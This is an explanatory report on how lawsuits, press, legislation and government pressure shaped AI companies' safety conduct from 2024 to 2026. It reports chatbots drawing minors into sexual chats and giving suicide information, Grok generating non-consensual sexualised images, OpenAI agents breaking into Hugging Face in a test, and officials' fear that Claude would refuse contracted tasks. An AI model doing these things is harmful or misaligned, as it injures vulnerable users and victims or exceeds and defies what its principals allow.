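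### Lawsuits over teenagers

Complaints about teenagers' use of chatbots came mostly from their parents, sometimes after a death. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of romantic and sexual conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The same day, Character.AI announced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Roose reported the case in The New York Times that week. In December two families in Texas also sued, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers.

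In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and that he had used it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI released the flattering update two weeks after his death, so it cannot have played a part. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can block ChatGPT at certain hours and may receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress.

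On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC can compel companies to answer, but this kind of inquiry does not require them to change anything.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines these as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Since 1 January 2026, companies that offer them have needed a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors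 that the chatbot is a machine and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law did not require companies to find out which users were minors.

Hours later, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless the companies could ensure the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*.

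On 29 October Character.AI went further than either bill by announcing that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit until the ban took full effect on 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers could still use the service to make videos and stories.

### Were the companies preparing for the law?

In September 2026 Newsom signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that companies must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children get at most an hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. Most of the duties take effect in July 2027.

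Comparing the two laws with the companies' measures gives a rough test of anticipatory compliance.

| Measure | What came just before | California law with a similar duty |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors, October 2024 | The Setzer suit | SB 243, in part, from January 2026 |
| ChatGPT gets parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine suit and the FTC inquiry | Adam's Law, from July 2027 |
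| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Several suits, the FTC inquiry and SB 243 | None |
| ChatGPT starts estimating users' ages, January 2026 | The same pressures | Adam's Law, from July 2027 |

SB 243 explains little of this. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, so Character.AI cannot have been preparing for it in 2024. The bill never required parental controls. Character.AI also excluded minors from open-ended chat, although the new law would have let the company keep them if it added some reminders and safeguards.

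The companies may have been trying to prevent stricter rules. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI's announcement. The company is unlikely to have made its decision overnight, but it could have expected such a bill, because Garcia and Raine's father had testified to the Senate in September.

Character.AI attributed the change to questions that news reports and regulators had raised about open-ended chat, "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). It did not mention the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to present a safety measure as a response to the case. In May 2025 a federal judge had let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI then faced a possible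 trial, and the risk of more suits from other families for as long as teenagers used the product.

The possibility of liability is therefore probably the best single explanation for Character.AI's measures. It fits the timing in 2024, when no companion chatbot bill was pending in California, and it explains why the company removed the activity itself instead of adding the warnings SB 243 called for. Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle with several of them in January 2026. No court in those cases decided whether the companies were liable, so the suits influenced the companies through their own estimates of what they might lose.

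The families would also dispute that Character.AI took these measures before the law required it to. They argued that ordinary negligence and product liability law already required the companies to protect children, which would mean Character.AI was complying late.

OpenAI faced similar pressure to Character.AI but kept teenagers on ChatGPT under new restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE, Character.AI expected to lose about 10 per cent of its 20 million users. It could survive that loss, whereas open-ended conversation is ChatGPT's entire product. Outside pressure very probably made both companies act, but their managers decided how far to go.

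### Separating the press from the lawsuits

The effects of lawsuits and journalism are almost impossible to separate in the Setzer and Raine cases. The families' complaints quoted the chatbots' messages, which gave reporters their most disturbing material, and the coverage reached other parents, lawyers and legislators. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* attributes lawmakers' interest in chatbots to a series of prominent incidents and lawsuits. Raine's mother spoke at the signing of the law that bears her son's name. Without the suits, there would have been much less to report and fewer witnesses for legislators to hear.

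Meta provides a clearer example of a company responding to the press alone. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, which was before the article came out. Two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid flirting with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them. By then Senator Hawley had opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies, so the later change could have had several causes.

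Companies can also influence the laws that follow. OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law when Newsom signed it. OpenAI already had parental controls and a system for estimating age, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival without them. The law still requires measures that neither company had adopted voluntarily, above all independent child safety audits, which Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes as the first such requirement in the country. It also makes it harder for companies to drop their protections after press coverage fades.

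### Do the measures protect teenagers?

There is little good evidence that chatbot companies' safety changes protect children. In September 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversations on Character.AI, held through accounts registered to children. The company had announced a separate model for teenagers nine months earlier. The groups wanted stricter rules and chose what to count as harmful, but a rate of one harmful interaction every few minutes suggests that the model was not enough.

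Ending open-ended chat removes the risk for every teenager Character.AI identifies. The company identifies them by combining its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. It is unknown how many teenagers still pass as adults or have moved to a service with weaker safeguards.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 per cent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the test and graded the answers with its own software. A Washington Post columnist got around the company's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account, which is one reason OpenAI also needed to estimate users' ages.

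From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These numbers will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more distress or better detection of it.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

At the end of December 2025, people on X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the edited images in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

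xAI's first response was dismissive. It answered reporters with an automatic message accusing the traditional media of lying. Musk posted laughing emojis under some of the edited pictures, then warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. On 9 January X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still offered it to everyone. The British prime minister's office objected that X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

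Indonesia then blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same on 11 January. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened a separate investigation on 14 January. That day X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where the images were illegal.

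Regulation and political pressure probably account for most of the difference between the two responses. The outrage was already intense when X introduced its paywall, and the main change over the next five days was that governments began to act. X also blocked some images only where they were illegal, which suggests that legal risk was a motive. But governments acted because journalists and victims had publicized the pictures. Without that publicity, Grok would probably have kept producing them for much longer.

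The second response did not fix the problem completely either. In mid-January, Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues to Grok and told it that the person in the picture had not consented. It still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. X had mainly restricted what Grok posted in public, where the pictures had caused the scandal.

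### From the scandal to the European ban

The Grok scandal also changed the law. Apps for digitally undressing people had been spreading for years, but the AI Act amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not ban them. The European Parliament and member governments added a ban after the scandal, and UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, attributes the ban to the outrage over Grok. The Act was already open for amendment, which helped because a separate law would probably have taken years.

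Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale or use of AI systems to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general tools that lack adequate safeguards against such use. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of the European Parliament behind the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to prohibit the technology itself because the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the platforms.

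X cannot have introduced its January 2026 restrictions to comply early with this ban, because the amendment did not yet exist. The ban mostly makes it more expensive for X and other large companies to loosen their safeguards again. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects it to at least make them think harder about preventing abuse.

Specialised undressing sites are a different problem, because the prohibited images are their whole business and bad publicity may even bring them customers. On the day the ban took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular ones, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. These companies are easier to fine than the sites and care more about their reputations.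 National authorities share responsibility for enforcing the ban, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed theirs 15 months after the deadline.

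## Frontier AI laws in the United States and the companies' part in writing them

OpenAI supported California's 2026 law on chatbots and children, but developers have done more to shape frontier AI laws, which aim to prevent disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Legislators in California and New York passed strict bills, most big companies lobbied against them, and the governors eventually signed weaker ones.

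### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The version the legislature passed in August barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

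Google, Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with such risks instead. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, including removing a planned state agency and limiting penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of them, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

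Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their uses were. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report stressed public disclosure, as did Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed this one, saying that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet Californian requirements by following European or federal ones. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

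| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | Yes | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | From 2026 | No |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
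| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also contained an audit requirement for a while, but legislators removed it shortly before the final vote.

The industry got rid of most of what it disliked, but its lobbying may not have been the reason. The legislature had passed SB 1047 despite the lobbying, so the companies needed to persuade only Governor Newsom. He might have shared the companies' doubts even without the lobbying, since California depends heavily on taxes from its technology industry.

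New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, written by state assemblyman Alex Bores, also prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to make it much more like SB 53, without the prohibition and with a maximum fine of $3 million. Two governors had now rejected the same duty after hearing similar objections from the same companies. However, Hochul could also use California's law to justify her changes, so New York is not an independent test.

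### What the state laws added

Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) outlines SB 53, RAISE and Illinois' SB 315. The leading companies were already doing much of what these laws require.

| Duty | Example in state law | Leading developers' earlier practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | California, New York | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published one by May 2024 |
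| Publish safety information about a new model | California, by the time of release | Common, but sometimes late |
| Report serious incidents to the state | California, New York | No regular reports |
| Have an independent auditor check compliance every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Outside experts tested some models, on terms the companies set |
| Pay a fine for violations | California, New York | None |

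The first two duties mostly required what companies already did, although they made it harder to stop. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later, a delay that would now violate SB 53. Companies also cannot opt out of SB 53, whereas Meta could refuse to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

SB 53 also lets California's attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, which was previously only a promise. One weakness of this power is that the company writes the plan and can loosen it later if it publishes the change and gives a reason. Another is that the fine is small. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have a plan, so the maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of any such developer's annual revenue. The EU can fine developers up to 3 per cent of theirs.

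The Illinois audits are the clearest addition, because no leading developer had regularly paid an outsider to check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast, so a company's involvement doesn't always remove the demanding parts of a bill. The resulting law may still suit the company, since a law OpenAI helped write is unlikely to contain anything OpenAI cannot accept. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the approach as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws create a national standard before Congress acts.

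### Attempts to override the states

Other parts of the industry wanted the federal government to replace the state laws, which is known as preemption. The trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that this would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, based on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

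In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic's lobbying against the ban irritated the White House. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. State officials from both parties had also objected, so the ban would probably have failed even without Anthropic's lobbying.

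Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but political pressure seems to have worked in Utah. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. The bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

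Colorado's case is harder to judge. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But the governor had disliked the original law from the start, and legislators had already postponed it once.

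Congress tried again in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would have overridden for three years state rules on how companies build AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026), and 203 state legislators signed a letter against the three-year override.

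Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft and on 23 July introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would override state rules for developers only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. In return, the federal government would get powers that no state had. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new official in the Commerce Department who would write detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the organisations that check developers' work. The government could also halt the deployment of a dangerous model.

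### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill, which Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

The draft would have let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department could not order a halt itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and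 no other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes further conditions. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would give no weight to the department's opinion. An order would lapse after 45 days, and the department would then have to prove everything again.

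Independent evaluators would check the companies and their models, and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The evaluators would only have to register with the department, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act.

AI safety advocates reacted furiously to Anthropic's leaked draft bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, who expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused the company of putting its business ahead of safety in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks officials should be able to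 stop a model before arguing the case in court, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

The critics also had a recent example in OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test in July. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not stop a model over an identical incident, because the break-in did not kill anyone or cost $1 billion.

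Bullock nevertheless called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said that other leading developers had proposed less. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on detailed rules and emergency shutdowns, but pointed out that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse those powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, given its disputes with the Trump administration. Wiblin understood the worry but thought Anthropic had chosen the wrong remedy. He thought its bill could have let state attorneys general go to the same court, so that a dangerous model would not stay in use merely because one cabinet member declined to act.

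David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objected by contrast that the draft's lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could bring much of Silicon Valley under the law and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики*.

### What Anthropic promised to change

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied publicly on 18 October. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published policy ideas written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. Mowshowitz reproduces much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

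| Objection | Cimino's answer |
|---|---|
| The bill takes too much power from the states | The wording was "not precise enough". A new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model |
| Stopping a model is too hard | Courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse, though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power |
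| The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is too high | It came from Californian law, but it was probably time to reconsider it |
| The bill ignores the summer's incidents | It already covered internal use and required companies to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems. Proposals on evaluators would follow |

The answer about the threshold is less convincing than it looks. SB 53 uses the same numbers to define the risks that a company must plan for, and it gives officials no power to stop a model. Anthropic's draft made those numbers a condition for emergency action, so officials would have to wait until such a disaster was imminent.

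Only the first answer committed Anthropic to rewriting specific wording. iXBT reported on 22 October that the company had not yet presented a final version. Wiblin, writing later, still described the rewrite as a plan. He added that it did not seem to let states stop the training or release of a model, which he considered the most important issue. The criticism is therefore known to have led only to a promise to change the draft and an admission from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company could have handled the matter better.

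The promised changes would bring the draft closer to Anthropic's earlier position. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the company wrote in June that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate".

### Was Anthropic afraid of losing staff?

Wiblin uses the episode to argue that criticism works on AI companies because many of their employees want to do the right thing. He says managers fear that if staff decide they are working for the bad guys, some will leave and good candidates will go elsewhere. If he is right, critics need to persuade only a small group of researchers and engineers who can easily find other jobs, rather than the public or Congress.

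Several facts fit this explanation. The angriest critics came from the AI safety community, where Anthropic recruits many of its employees. Mowshowitz wrote that he published his first attack quickly so that Anthropic's staff could look into the draft and ask questions. The company answered within two days, over a weekend, and in all four points in the table it was responding to people who wanted a stronger bill, not to Sacks.

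But Anthropic also needed votes. Most Democrats in Congress opposed weakening the state laws, and the party looked likely to win the House of Representatives in November. A lobbyist who wanted the bill to pass would have made the same concessions even if no employee had complained. Anthropic told both lawmakers and the public that it would rewrite the text. Wiblin cites no resignation or internal message here that would show staff pressure, and he ends by urging employees to speak up. Fear of losing staff is a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence is not enough to distinguish it from the wish to win over Congress.

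Either way, most employees and outside critics could not have objected to the draft without the leak, because Anthropic had shown it to only a few offices. Congressional staff might have asked for some of the same changes in private, but probably later and with less urgency.

### Money and the midterm elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws, largely through super PACs. These groups can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, while Anthropic and Amodei gave money to Public First, which wants stricter rules.

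| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They overstate Leading the Future's success, because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won without help. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in competitive races went to losing candidates. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

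Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. The group had spent $8 million against him, but Public First had spent $15 million in his favour, so money alone cannot explain the result. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won his House race with Public First's support.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. These results are limited evidence of public support for frontier AI laws. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the anger to data centres, and a voter who objects to one nearby may have no opinion about safety audits. A swing that large would also have defeated many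 Republicans whatever their views on AI.

Public hostility changed how the companies spent their money. Before the vote, Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the elections, and Brockman withdrew a promised $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites The New York Times. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* found that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election. Leading the Future may still have discouraged some legislators from proposing AI laws, since they had seen what happened to Bores, but this effect can't be measured by counting bills that were never introduced.

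### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a stricter FRONTIER Act. The new version would set minimum rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports and leave stronger state laws in force. The original bill would have replaced state rules on those subjects. The new version would also let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, had asked in July for ways to act before a catastrophe was imminent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

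The election probably explains part of this shift, because Trahan will need fewer Republican votes in the new Congress. The summer's incidents explain part of it too. In August, well before the election, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that another Democrat wanted to change the bill in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

As of early December, the FRONTIER Act was not law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a vote in December, but the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Trump could also veto a stricter version, and the Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes.

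### Who supplies regulators with evidence

If the FRONTIER Act passes, companies will get another chance to shape it. The July version gives officials 180 days to write three sets of detailed rules. Federal agencies usually have to publish drafts of such rules and consider public comments. Some scholars fear that AI companies will dominate this process by supplying technical information that nobody else has.

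*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this fear using 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length.

Businesses submitted 709 of these comments, more than any other group, but cited sources less often than every group except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

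Over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and businesses were not unusual in this. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

Companies therefore do not seem to overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments. But the study counts citations, and a company can describe its own systems in detail without citing anything. The study also leaves out private meetings, lobbying and negotiations like those Anthropic and OpenAI joined in Illinois. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which businesses had more influence than other commenters on the final text of federal rules. If that also holds for AI, companies have more influence on the rules than other commenters despite citing less evidence.

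## White House and Pentagon pressure on AI developers

While Congress argued over the FRONTIER Act, the White House and the Defense Department were already trying to change AI companies' behavior without a new law. They asked for promises, bargained over contracts and used existing laws against individual companies. An order to one company can be legally binding, but it works much like political pressure because officials can threaten it, negotiate over it and lift it within weeks.

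### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft, make it easier for outsiders to report faults, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They also promised to publish what their models could and could not do, to research risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as disease. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

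*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed list of actions and scored all 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they took them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was a little over 50 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

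These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its weights well but say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. The commitments were also often too vague to tell what would fulfil them.

A high score doesn't show that the White House changed anything either. OpenAI had paid outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the commitments. Google launched a tool for watermarking AI images about five weeks after the commitments, so it must have started the work earlier. The commitments probably had more effect on companies that were not already doing these things, but most of those companies got the lowest scores.

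Signing the promises did not require any company to give up business that a rival could then take. It is harder to say whether the promises outlasted the Biden administration. The White House never set up a way to monitor compliance or to tell the public how companies were doing. By the time Biden left office in January 2025, most of the large developers had made similar promises at the Seoul summit, and the EU's AI Act was about to make some of them compulsory. Good conduct after that date could therefore have resulted from the White House promises, the Seoul promises or the Act.

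### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's petition to the D.C. Circuit, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

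If the account is right, the department had already got most of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining. Anthropic has an interest in appearing flexible, but the department doesn't seem to have complained about any other restriction. It objected on principle. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that the department would not let a private vendor decide how the military used a product the military had bought. The contract was worth up to $200 million.

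The dispute became public in February 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed making Anthropic supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Dario Amodei still refused to remove the two limits.

The government then tried to cut Anthropic off instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. They ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

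### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026) describes the statute at issue in the D.C. Circuit as the broader of the two.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation temporarily, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
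| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| Latest known position | Permanently blocked | In force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

A San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. An internal Pentagon memorandum is strong evidence of that motive, because it gave the company's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level. The government argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to Claude after installation, but Lin found that the company had no such access in national security systems.

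The government's other actions also made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin pointed out that Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology days before he labelled the company a danger. She also noted that officials were still discussing working with Anthropic on sensitive uses of Mythos, its most capable model. In her March ruling, she had written that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)).

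The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, after weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

In September the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

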